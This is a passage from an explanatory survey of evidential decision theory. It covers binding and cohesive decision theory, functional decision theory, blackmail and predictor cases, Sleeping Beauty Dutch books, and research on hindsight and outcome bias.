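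In the transparent problem, the evidential agent also finds the contract attractive. The penalty will make her leave the $1,000 behind, so signing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 300,000 = $690,000, and not signing is worth $11,000. Unlike the causal agent, she will sign even after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, provided the boxes are still covered and the predictor foresees signatures as reliably as anything else.

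A commitment only helps if the agent makes it early enough, though. A homeowner who first hears of the termite predictor when she opens its letter had no earlier chance to commit to not paying, and by EDT she should pay.

Some philosophers think this is bad luck, not a fault in the theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, traces the idea to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so EDT and CDT both tell her to accept every offer, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself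 at the start to a large finite number of pieces, she would, and she would stay in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself rather than the theory. Meacham generalises their view as the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. Under this principle, EDT's behaviour in both the transparent problem and XOR Blackmail wouldn't count against it.

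Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it to an older attempt to defend decision theories by appealing to acts chosen at random, which he thinks fails for similar reasons. He also points out that "binding" could mean either that an agent has extra options, such as a contract, or that she has extra willpower and always carries out her plans. Only the extra options help someone who follows EDT. Willpower changes nothing if she plans to do what EDT will recommend at each step, and if she carries out any other plan, she has stopped following EDT.

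The principle also seems too lenient. The homeowner with the letter is asking which of her actual options to take, and telling her that EDT would have served her well if she had had different options doesn't answer her question.

Meacham's alternative is *cohesive decision theory*. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, the agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone had made predictions about her. This applies even if she never made such a commitment, so she leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent problem and refuses to pay the termite predictor.

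### Choosing what one's reasoning will output

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdicts using a different theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT). In FDT, the agent regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function whose inputs are her beliefs, her goals and what she has observed. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange from MIRI, the research institute that developed the theory, says the agent should choose the output with the best effects across every instance of her decision algorithm.

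For each act, she imagines that the function outputs that act, then changes everything that depends on the output and leaves the rest of the world as it is. A reliable predictor's forecast depends on the output because the predictor has modelled the function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but anyone who imagines one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 should imagine the other's answer changing too.

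In the transparent problem, an agent who sees a full box imagines her function responding to a full box with "take both". In that imagined world, the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty. Her expected payoffs are $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, as in the second and fourth rows of the policy table, so she leaves the $1,000 behind. In XOR Blackmail, a different output changes whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites, so she refuses to pay.

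FDT differs from EDT applied to policies. A policy of smoking could be just as much evidence of the lesion as an act of smoking, so an evidential agent who chose her policy early might still abstain. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion isn't a model of her reasoning and so stays the same when she imagines choosing differently. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents FDT as a solution to the counterexamples facing both EDT and causal decision theory. It argues that the correlation between paying and a sound house is spurious, since infestations are equally common whether or not people would pay, while the correlation between psychological twins' choices is a good reason to cooperate.

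FDT therefore needs a way to tell which correlations depend on the agent's decision function. This is easy in XOR Blackmail, but harder when a predictor relies on a brain scan. The scan may reveal the reasoning that will produce the agent's choice, or only some property that one-boxers happen to share, like the blue eyes in Bluecomb. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody yet has a method for discovering such dependencies from observation, and that this is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Their own calculations take the dependencies as given. The calculations also require the agent to reason about what would follow if a function had an output that, mathematically, it doesn't have. There is no accepted theory of how to do this, although mathematicians seem to do something similar when they explore the consequences of a conjecture that may be false.

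### How much should the agent set aside?

An evidential theorist who would rather not introduce a new kind of dependence can keep ordinary conditional probabilities but set aside some of what she now knows when she applies them. She asks which policy would be the best news given what remains, and follows it. She can still act on the information she set aside, because the policy can prescribe a different act for each thing she might learn.

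Two judgements favour evaluating policies from an earlier position, which respects both. The first is that the twins in the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate if they are copies of one computer program with identical inputs, and so are certain to choose alike. Someone who accepts this has a reason to let correlations without causation count. The second, suggested by XOR Blackmail, is that it is a mistake to count every such correlation *after* the evidence has come in.

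It is much less clear which position to use. In the three predictor cases, it seems natural to set aside the sight of the money, the letter and the result of the toss, while keeping the knowledge that there is a predictor and how it works. That choice needs a justification, because going back further can reverse the advice. Suppose there are two predictors, and at the start of her life an agent thinks she is equally likely to meet either one. The first is the predictor in the transparent problem. The second never offers any boxes. It infallibly forecasts what she would do if the first one showed her a full box, and gives her $1,000,000 if she would take both. From that early position:

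V(plan to take one box if full) = 0.5 × 990,010 + 0.5 × 0 = $495,005

V(plan to take both if full) = 0.5 × 11,000 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $505,500

Years later, she meets the first predictor and sees a full box. If she evaluates her policy from the beginning of her life, she should take both boxes, but if she sets aside only what she can see in the box, she should leave the $1,000 behind. Cohesive decision theory does specify the position from which she should evaluate her policy, but her choice then depends on how likely she once thought she was to meet another predictor, whom she now knows she hasn't met.

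A similar difficulty arises if the mugger uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose the mugger asks the agent for $100 if the millionth digit is even, and rewards her for having a policy of paying if it is odd. An agent who has already calculated the digit would have to decide whether to set aside a mathematical truth.

### Knowingly taking less

The main objection to all these proposals is that they can require an agent to choose a worse outcome when she knows exactly what her options are. The objection is strongest in a second blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she sends $1,000 within a day. Publication would also harm the blackmailer, who therefore starts the program only after predicting that she will pay. Once the program is running, EDT and CDT both recommend paying, which makes people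 who follow them good targets.

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent who would refuse never receives a threat. Suppose instead that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse. Refusing then costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. It recommends this even to someone who has been threatened because of such a mistake, and who knows that refusing will expose her secret and lose her $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

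Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she should be the kind of agent who refuses, because such agents do better on average. They also ask whether anyone would want a beloved daughter to follow a theory that left her worse off. Schwarz describes them as judging whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent.

This is a good reason to want the disposition, and to acquire it if one can, but it doesn't show that each act the disposition produces is rational. A large enough prize for believing that the earth is flat would make the belief worth acquiring, even though the belief would still be false. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a prize rewards a way of thinking, whereas their predictors respond only to what people would do. This makes the problems fairer, but someone holding the blackmail letter can accept that they are fair and still ask why she should lose a million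 dollars just because the disposition does better on average. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce think it can be rational to commit to an act and also rational not to do it when the time comes.

In the transparent problem, the objection is stronger if the predictor can be wrong. If the predictor is infallible, nobody leaves with $1,001,000, so an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind hasn't passed up an outcome that anyone could have had. If it errs once in 100 times, a few people leave with $1,001,000, and the agent looking at a full box could be one of them. Counterfactual mugging is harder for defenders of policies, because the objection applies even if the predictor is infallible. When the coin lands heads, people who refuse keep their $100, and people who pay get nothing for it.

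## What if the agent does not know which moment or which copy it is?

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is, not about what the world is like. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) adapts John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library at Stanford. Lingens picks up a biography of himself, written by an oracle, which gives the floor and aisle where Lingens is standing on today's date. He still can't find his way out, because he lacks the self-locating belief that he is Lingens.

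This kind of ignorance affects EDT's advice because an agent who can't tell two moments apart will probably choose the same way at both. Her choice now is therefore evidence about her choice at the other moment.

### One coin, one or two awakenings

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, from a 2000 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, and every awakening seems the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

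"Halfers", including Lewis, say that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. They argue that she was 50% confident in heads on Sunday and learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes, since she already knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders", including Elga, say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

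Elga's main argument needs only one run of the experiment. If Beauty learned that the coin landed tails, she should find Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because she can't distinguish them. If she learned that it was Monday, she should find heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. The only credences that satisfy both conditions are 1/3 for Monday with heads, 1/3 for Monday with tails and 1/3 for Tuesday with tails.

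Halfers disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be if she learns that it is Monday. Lewis thought it should rise to 2/3, while "double halfers" think it should stay at 1/2. Briggs prefers the double-halfer view, partly because Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a pair of bets, one on Sunday and one on Monday, that would cost a Beauty who followed Lewis money however the coin landed.

Philosophers still disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends a credence of 1/2 in heads. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against Lewis's version of this view by supposing that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she is 50% confident of heads. When the researchers wake her, she learns that today is a day on which they wake her, so her credence in heads should drop below 1/2.

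### A bet at every awakening

Suppose the researchers offer Beauty a bet each time she wakes. If she accepts, she loses $19 if the coin landed heads and wins $6 if it landed tails. If the coin landed tails, she gets the offer twice. (This is Briggs's bet with convenient numbers filled in.)

Beauty is sure she will answer the same way each time, because she will have the same beliefs, desires and decision rule. Under EDT, accepting now is therefore evidence that she accepts at every awakening, which would earn her $12 if the coin landed tails. CDT counts only the $6 from the present bet, because accepting today does not affect what she does on the other day.

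| | Credence in heads: 1/2 | Credence in heads: 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1/2 × (−19) + 1/2 × 12 = −$3.50 | 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 12 ≈ +$1.67 |
| CDT | 1/2 × (−19) + 1/2 × 6 = −$6.50 | 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 6 ≈ −$2.33 |

On Sunday, everyone would agree that accepting the bet at every awakening is a bad plan, because its expected value is −$3.50. Only the evidential thirder accepts the bet when she wakes. She counts the extra awakening twice, once when she raises her credence in tails because tails brings two awakenings, and again when she doubles the winnings.

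The general pattern is easier to see in symbols. For each way W that the coin might land, let P(W) be its probability on Sunday, N(W) the number of awakenings it brings, and X(W) what the bet pays at each one. The value of a plan to accept every time is

the sum, over all W, of P(W) × N(W) × X(W)

An evidential halfer uses exactly this formula, because she expects her choices to match and so multiplies each payoff by N(W). A causal thirder accepts the same bets, because she weights her credences by N(W) instead. An evidential thirder does both, so she multiplies by N(W) squared.

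A causal halfer leaves N(W) out altogether, which leads to a different mistake. In a 2004 paper, Christopher Hitchcock describes a bookmaker who offers her two kinds of bet. On Sunday, she can win $15 on tails or lose $15 on heads. At each awakening, she can win $10 on heads or lose $10 on tails. She thinks both are fair, and a few extra cents would persuade her to accept. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. Either way, she loses $5 overall. An evidential halfer avoids this loss by refusing the second kind of bet, which is worth −$5 to her.

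A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each acceptable on their own but together certain to lose money. Briggs found one for evidential thirders. Before offering the $19 bet, the bookmaker offers Beauty a Sunday bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. It is worth $1.50 to her, so she takes it. She then accepts the $19 bet each time she wakes, and ends up losing $2 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

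Briggs also proved that evidential halfers and causal thirders are immune to Dutch books, as long as every awakening gives Beauty the same information. Briggs concluded that evidential theorists should be halfers and causal theorists thirders. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) similarly pairs EDT with double halving in games where a player forgets her earlier moves.

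Briggs also argues for the same pairing on grounds of accuracy. Suppose Beauty wants her credence to be as close to the truth as possible, and measures inaccuracy by squared error. If she adds up her errors over all her awakenings, the best credence in heads is 1/3, because an error in the tails case counts twice. If she averages her errors within each case, the best credence is 1/2. Briggs argues that causal theorists should care about the total and evidential theorists about the average.

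### Should beliefs depend on decision theory?

It seems odd that Beauty should choose a decision rule before deciding how confident to be about the coin. Briggs admits that this mixes practical and epistemic rationality, but points out that the usual arguments for having probabilistic credences are also partly practical.

The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that evidential theorists can be thirders despite the Dutch book. Its author is unsure whether EDT is correct, and thinks it would be bizarre to adjust beliefs about the world to fit that uncertainty. The post also argues that Beauty makes no mistake when she accepts the second bet, because on waking she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and should act on that belief.

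This can seem sensible to her. Once she has taken the Sunday bet, accepting the other bet guarantees a loss of $2. If she refuses it, she gains $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, so with a credence of 1/3 in heads she expects to lose about $3.67. She therefore takes the certain loss, though on Sunday she would have paid up to $3.50 to commit herself to refusing.

The post compares this with refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because refusing the mugger leaves the agent $100 better off in the actual world. Beauty doesn't know how the coin landed, but she knows she will lose money either way. The evidential thirder can still reply that refusing would probably have been worse, and her credences are consistent with this. The objection to her has to rest on something other than her credences, namely the idea that a rational person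 with no new evidence about the coin shouldn't need protection from her own later choices.

### Copies instead of days

An agent may also be unsure which of several copies of herself she is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies this idea to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor makes its forecast by running a simulation of the agent, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, even CDT favours one-boxing, by an expected $499,500.

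Their next example has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Its forecasts are therefore right 75% of the time. One agent chooses on heads and two choose on tails, so a halfer's credence that she is the simulation is 1/4 and a thirder's is 1/3.

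An evidential agent can justify one-boxing without simulations, but she can double count here too. As a thirder, she is 2/3 confident that the predictor ran a simulation, so she puts its accuracy at 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 83%. With the usual stakes, this doesn't change her choice. But suppose the transparent box holds $600,000. At the true accuracy of 75%, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $850,000. The evidential thirder values one-boxing at about $833,000 and two-boxing at about $767,000, so she takes one box. A causal thirder takes both, which is the better plan here.

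Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, CDT permits an agent to follow the policy that is best to choose in advance if the agent has suitable beliefs about being a simulation. They also describe problems where no reasonable self-locating beliefs have this effect. In those problems, small changes in the agent's policy produce sudden jumps in the behaviour that depends on that policy.

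### A sure loss for halfers too

Briggs's proof of immunity assumes that all of Beauty's awakenings give her the same information, but a trivial detail can change that. In *Technicolor Beauty*, a variant by Michael Titelbaum, a friend leaves a red sheet of paper in her room on one day and a blue sheet on the other, choosing the order at random. Suppose she wakes and sees red. This rules out heads with blue on Monday, since she would then have slept through the red day. Three equally likely combinations remain, and only one of them has heads. So by Briggs's version of the halfer's rule, her credence in heads should be 1/3, although the colour has nothing to do with the coin. Seeing blue would have had the same effect. Briggs counts this instability against halfers and so, weakly, against EDT. (Some halfers interpret their rule in a way that keeps the answer at 1/2.)

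The coloured paper also brings back the double counting, because Beauty now has a thirder's credence and, unless she thinks colour affects her decisions, still expects to choose the same way on the other day. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) uses this to construct bets that guarantee a loss for every evidential theorist, halfer or thirder.

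To avoid disputes about the credences, Conitzer has the researchers wake Beauty on both days whatever happens. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the *opposite* of Monday's colour. Suppose she wakes in a white room. There are three equally likely possibilities:

1. It is Monday, and tomorrow's room will be grey.
2. It is Monday, and tomorrow's room will be black.
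3. It is Tuesday, and yesterday's room was black.

Halfers and thirders agree on these credences, since she wakes twice in every case and sees white only once. She should therefore be 2/3 confident that the second coin landed "opposite". The bookmaker offers one bet on Sunday and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room:

| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 |
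| Bet in a white or black room | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected value of +1, so she accepts it under either theory. In a white room, a causal agent values the other bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An evidential agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one, so she values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4 and accepts. By symmetry, she also accepts in a black room, and she is certain to lose 2 overall.

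Conitzer traces the error to a kind of selection bias. When the agent is in a white room, she counts the bets she would accept in black rooms, but only in the cases where both white and black rooms occur, which are the ones where she wins. A black-room bet loses when the rooms are black and then grey, and seeing a white room rules that case out.

She could escape if her choice in a white room were no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable for her to believe this without special information, such as a brain scan showing that different parts of her brain handle the two colours. Similarly, if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right. Even if the link is imperfect, EDT recommends the bet with these payoffs whenever she is more than 33 percentage points more likely to accept in a black room if she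 accepts in a white room than if she refuses there.

The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks. He could sleep and wake on the same schedule, take the same drug, and offer the bets knowing only the colour of the room. Beauty can still lose even if she knows his entire strategy on Sunday.

The problem also arises without memory loss. Conitzer replaces the white and black awakenings with two women who reason alike and bet from a joint account. The researchers wake one or both of them, in separate rooms. If the women follow evidential decision theory, each treats her own acceptance as evidence that the other accepts, and the account is certain to lose 2. Conitzer admits that a sure loss for two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss for one, because rational people can end up with results that all of them dislike, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But these women,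 unlike the prisoners, want the same thing.

Conitzer thinks this is a serious problem for EDT, though the argument applies only where an act is evidence about other choices like it, not where it is evidence about a lesion or a predictor's forecast. The forum post that defends evidential thirders concludes instead that if evidential halfers can also face a sure loss, avoiding Dutch books isn't a reason for evidential theorists to prefer 1/2.

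### Paying for a red light

Isaacs and Levinstein support Lewis's comparison of the evidential agent to an ostrich with a case that involves no bets. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails, but first he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise green. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it will be red in any later round. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John knows all this, and is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

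If he doesn't pay, then both lights are genuine, and his credence that he faces torture is 0.9.

If he does pay, there are two possible sequences. He may see red in both rounds, with the first light genuine and the second rigged. The one genuine red light makes torture 90% likely. Or he may see green and then red, both genuine, which cancel out and leave torture 50% likely. John doesn't know which sequence he is in, so his credence in torture is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore good news, and under EDT he should pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture.

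Counting prisoners shows where the good news comes from. If 1,000 prisoners pay when they see red and another 1,000 don't, the coin lands tails for 500 in each group.

| | Never pay | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners tortured | 500 | 500 |
| Red lights seen by those tortured | 900 | 945 |
| Red lights seen by those released | 100 | 145 |
| Share of red lights that precede torture | 90% | 86.7% |

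Rigging the device affects only prisoners who would otherwise have seen red and then green. Of these, 45 face torture and 45 don't. Paying therefore adds the same number of red lights to each group, which makes a red light a slightly weaker sign of torture without saving anyone from it. If John gives the same weight to every red light he might be looking at, then under EDT he should pay as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him.

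Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people a day before they get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. Nobody should pay the extra fee, even according to EDT, since paying now is no evidence about future migraines. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid for false ones in the past. John in effect pays now to have evidence that he paid earlier. According to both CDT and functional decision theory, he should keep his dollar. He can't defend the payment as a precaution, as the agent who paid not to look in the opaque box could, because no later choice affects whether he is tortured.

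They add that the tickle defence can't help, because the case depends on what John does in the other round, not on the desires behind it. That is right if he is certain that his choices match even when he slips. They also say the case works without certainty, but if his choices match only because one settled disposition produces both, and he can recognise it in himself, then he learns nothing more about the other round by paying now and should keep the dollar. They accept that a ratifiability condition would probably change the verdict too, but they doubt such conditions for other reasons, including that some problems have no ratifiable act.

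### If only facts about the world count

The argument depended on "I am seeing red *now*" being evidence about the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein consider an opposing view, which Titelbaum calls the *Relevance Limiting Thesis*. Under this thesis, evidence about an agent's own place in the world should not change her credences about what the world is like. The thesis supports the halfer's answer, since Beauty learns nothing new about the world when she wakes.

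For John, seeing a red light then amounts to learning that he sees red at least once. This rules out two green lights and nothing else. Its probability is 0.59 whether or not he is someone who pays, because paying can't affect anything until he has already seen red. In the following calculation, the three terms in brackets are the probabilities, given tails, of red then red, red then green, and green then red:

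P(torture | red, does not pay) = 0.5 × (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 0.59 = 0.495 / 0.59 ≈ 0.84

P(torture | red, pays) = 0.5 × (0.90 + 0 + 0.09) / 0.59 = 0.495 / 0.59 ≈ 0.84

Paying turns the red-then-green cases into red-then-red cases, but all of them already counted as seeing red at least once. So paying brings no good news, and an evidential agent who accepts the thesis keeps his dollar.

Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this rescues EDT. They report a general consensus that the thesis is false, and describe one of its odd consequences. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John is certain to see both colours at some point, whichever way the coin landed. Under the thesis, he would learn nothing about the coin from the flashes, although each sequence is as easy to recognise as the single flash it replaced.

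They also change the case so that the thesis no longer matters, using the same device as the coloured paper. Another coin decides whether the light is bright in the first round and dim in the second, or the reverse, so John can never have the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he learns a fact about the world, that it contains a dim red light. His credence in torture is then 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 if he doesn't pay for red lights and 0.4725 / 0.545 ≈ 0.867 if he does. All the major views about self-locating belief give these figures.

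In this variant, a payment can affect only the next light, which has the other brightness. So when John is looking at a dim red light, the good news comes entirely from his paying after bright ones. If he paid only after dim red lights, his credence in torture would stay at 0.9. If he paid only after bright ones, it would be 0.867, and he could keep the dollar he is now holding. Isaacs and Levinstein say that he would prefer paying after any red light to these mixed plans, but they don't give the calculation, and their own figures don't seem to support the claim. Their verdict still follows if we assume, as we didn't need to in the original, that his choice about a dim light is good evidence of his choice about a bright one. Conitzer defended this assumption for white and black rooms, and it is just as plausible here.

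For readers who think that forgetting is a failure of rationality, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest giving John a twin who is sure to make the same choices. They don't spell out the details, but the captors could show the first light to one twin and the second to the other, without telling either which light is his, and use a single coin toss to decide what happens to both. A twin who sees red and pays then has the same reason to be slightly less afraid, though neither twin has forgotten anything.

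The case seems to have drawn no published reply by late 2026. Evidential theorists could reply that an agent should choose her policy in advance, which works for John, for Beauty and for Conitzer's coloured rooms. Before the first light, a policy of paying costs John $1.09 on average and leaves his chance of torture at 50%, so EDT advises against it. As the forum post notes, an agent who chooses this way makes the same decisions whether she is a halfer or a thirder. But John is in the cell looking at a red light, and to refuse to pay on these grounds he has to set aside the evidence that he sees it.

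## Does the outcome of an act show whether it was the right choice?

People who judge an act afterwards are in the opposite position to John's. They have evidence the agent lacked, and must set it aside to see the choice as she did.

Suppose a bettor is 60% confident that a horse will win. A $10 bet gains her $10 if the horse wins and loses her $10 if it doesn't, so her expected gain is 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2, and she takes the bet. The horse loses. The next day, a vet who examined the horse before the race reports that it was in excellent condition. Anyone who had known this would have put its chance of winning at 75%.

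| Basis for judging the bet | Chance of winning | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| What the bettor knew | 60% | +$2 |
| What the vet's report adds | 75% | +$5 |
| How the race ended | 0% | −$10 |

EDT and CDT both define the right act by the agent's credences when she chooses, so whether her bet was right depends on what she knew then. The vet's report shows that the bet was even better than she thought, although it lost. If the vet had found a torn tendon instead, the bet would have been bad given the vet's information but still good given hers. If asking the vet was easy, one could then criticise her for not asking, but that was a separate choice from the bet.

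### Knowing how it turned out

People find it hard to separate these judgements. In classic experiments reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence giving the outcome. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

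The English-speaking students who read only the account gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, and in every one, people who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than people who were not. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group of students, those who read that the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 out of 7, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

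In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. When he asked others to guess how students who didn't know the outcome had answered, the difference was 8.7 points. Psychologists call this tendency *hindsight bias*.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists another failure from 2024. Both that study and the Brazilian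 one looked at depressive symptoms and reported their results in almost the same words, so they may not be independent.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies have found hindsight bias in many experimental and real-world settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect on it. The bias is probably real, but its size with Fischhoff's own materials is uncertain.

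### Rating a decision by its result

Someone judging a decision might know exactly how likely each outcome was and still think worse of the decision because it ended badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for this *outcome bias* by giving 20 students 15 short medical cases that stated the probabilities. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead.

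The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with instructions to judge the quality of the thinking behind it. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, decisions scored 0.70 higher after a success. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which may have reduced the measured effect.

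Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even when the operation failed, they thought on average that the decision had been right, though they were less sure of it. The gap was larger when the physician had made the decision (1.36 points) than when the patient had (0.86). This study is much better evidence than the original experiment, though it covers only one medical case.

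Most of these participants also thought that the outcome *should* count, and rated its importance above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people said it shouldn't, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Calling the effect a bias therefore relies on a view of good decisions that most participants didn't express. Baron and Hershey defend that view by arguing that the outcome can't help anyone make the decision, because nobody knows it at the time.

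### When a result is good evidence

Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes are sometimes evidence about the quality of a decision. If we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some evidence that she took a large risk, so it is reasonable to investigate a space-shuttle accident. Outcomes can also improve later decisions. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the deck, but someone who draws one from an ordinary deck and puts it back learns nothing about the next draw.

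Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that even Fischhoff's effect need not be a mistake. One of his examples is a juror who must decide how probable a train derailment was, given the evidence available beforehand. Suppose she thinks that this evidence supported a probability of either 10% or 30%, and finds the two equally plausible. Her estimate is 20%. Learning that a train did derail makes the higher figure three times as plausible as the lower one, so her estimate should rise to

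0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%

The forum post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* applies similar reasoning to people who are unsure what they themselves thought beforehand.

This could explain much of what Fischhoff found. With four possible outcomes, the average starting estimate is 25%. A reader who thinks the account supports either 9% or 41% should raise her estimate to about 35% when she learns that the outcome occurred, a rise close to the average in his first experiment. The ratings of the bypass operation are harder to defend in this way, because the researchers told everyone the risk was 8%.

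### The farmer's critics

A commenter on *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* suspects that people judge evidential agents with "some sort of hindsight bias". For example, if the farmer is 20% confident that wet ground brings rain, then on the earlier figures, running the sprinkler is worth 0.2 × 48 − 5 = 4.6 more to her than leaving it off. A critic who knows that sprinklers don't bring rain calculates that running it is worth 5 less.

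Both calculations are correct, given what each person knows. The critic hasn't seen whether it rained, so she isn't judging the farmer by the outcome. But if she calls the farmer irrational, she is mistakenly judging her by information the farmer didn't have. So the commenter is right about the ignorant farmer, and CDT would give that farmer the same advice.

### Mary sees the boxes

In Newcomb's problem, anyone who learns what is in the opaque box will rank two-boxing higher, whatever the box contains. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, uses this fact to argue against EDT. In his version of the problem, Mary can take only an opaque box, which holds $10 or nothing, or take it along with a second box that holds $1. The predictor is 90% reliable.

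V(one box) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

She types her choice into a computer, and the game-master will read it an hour later and pay her. In the meantime, she sees what is in the boxes, but by then she no longer fully trusts her memory of what she typed.

| News about what she typed | Before she sees the contents | If she sees $10 | If she sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
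| One box | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 2 | 11 | 1 |

Once Mary knows what is in the boxes, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. Learning that she took both boxes would then mean only that she was getting an extra dollar. EDT recommended taking one box even though she was certain, when she typed her choice, that within the hour she would hope she had taken both.

Because her memory is uncertain, both acts still have a positive probability, so she can compare their value as news. Arntzenius also gives a version without forgetting, in which Mary shares a bank account with Rosie and sees what is in Rosie's boxes, but doesn't know what Rosie chose. He answers the objection that past acts don't have expected utilities by pointing out that Mary still has credences and utilities, so the formula still applies. An evidential theorist has little reason to disagree, since Jeffrey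 was willing to assign a news value even to tomorrow's weather.

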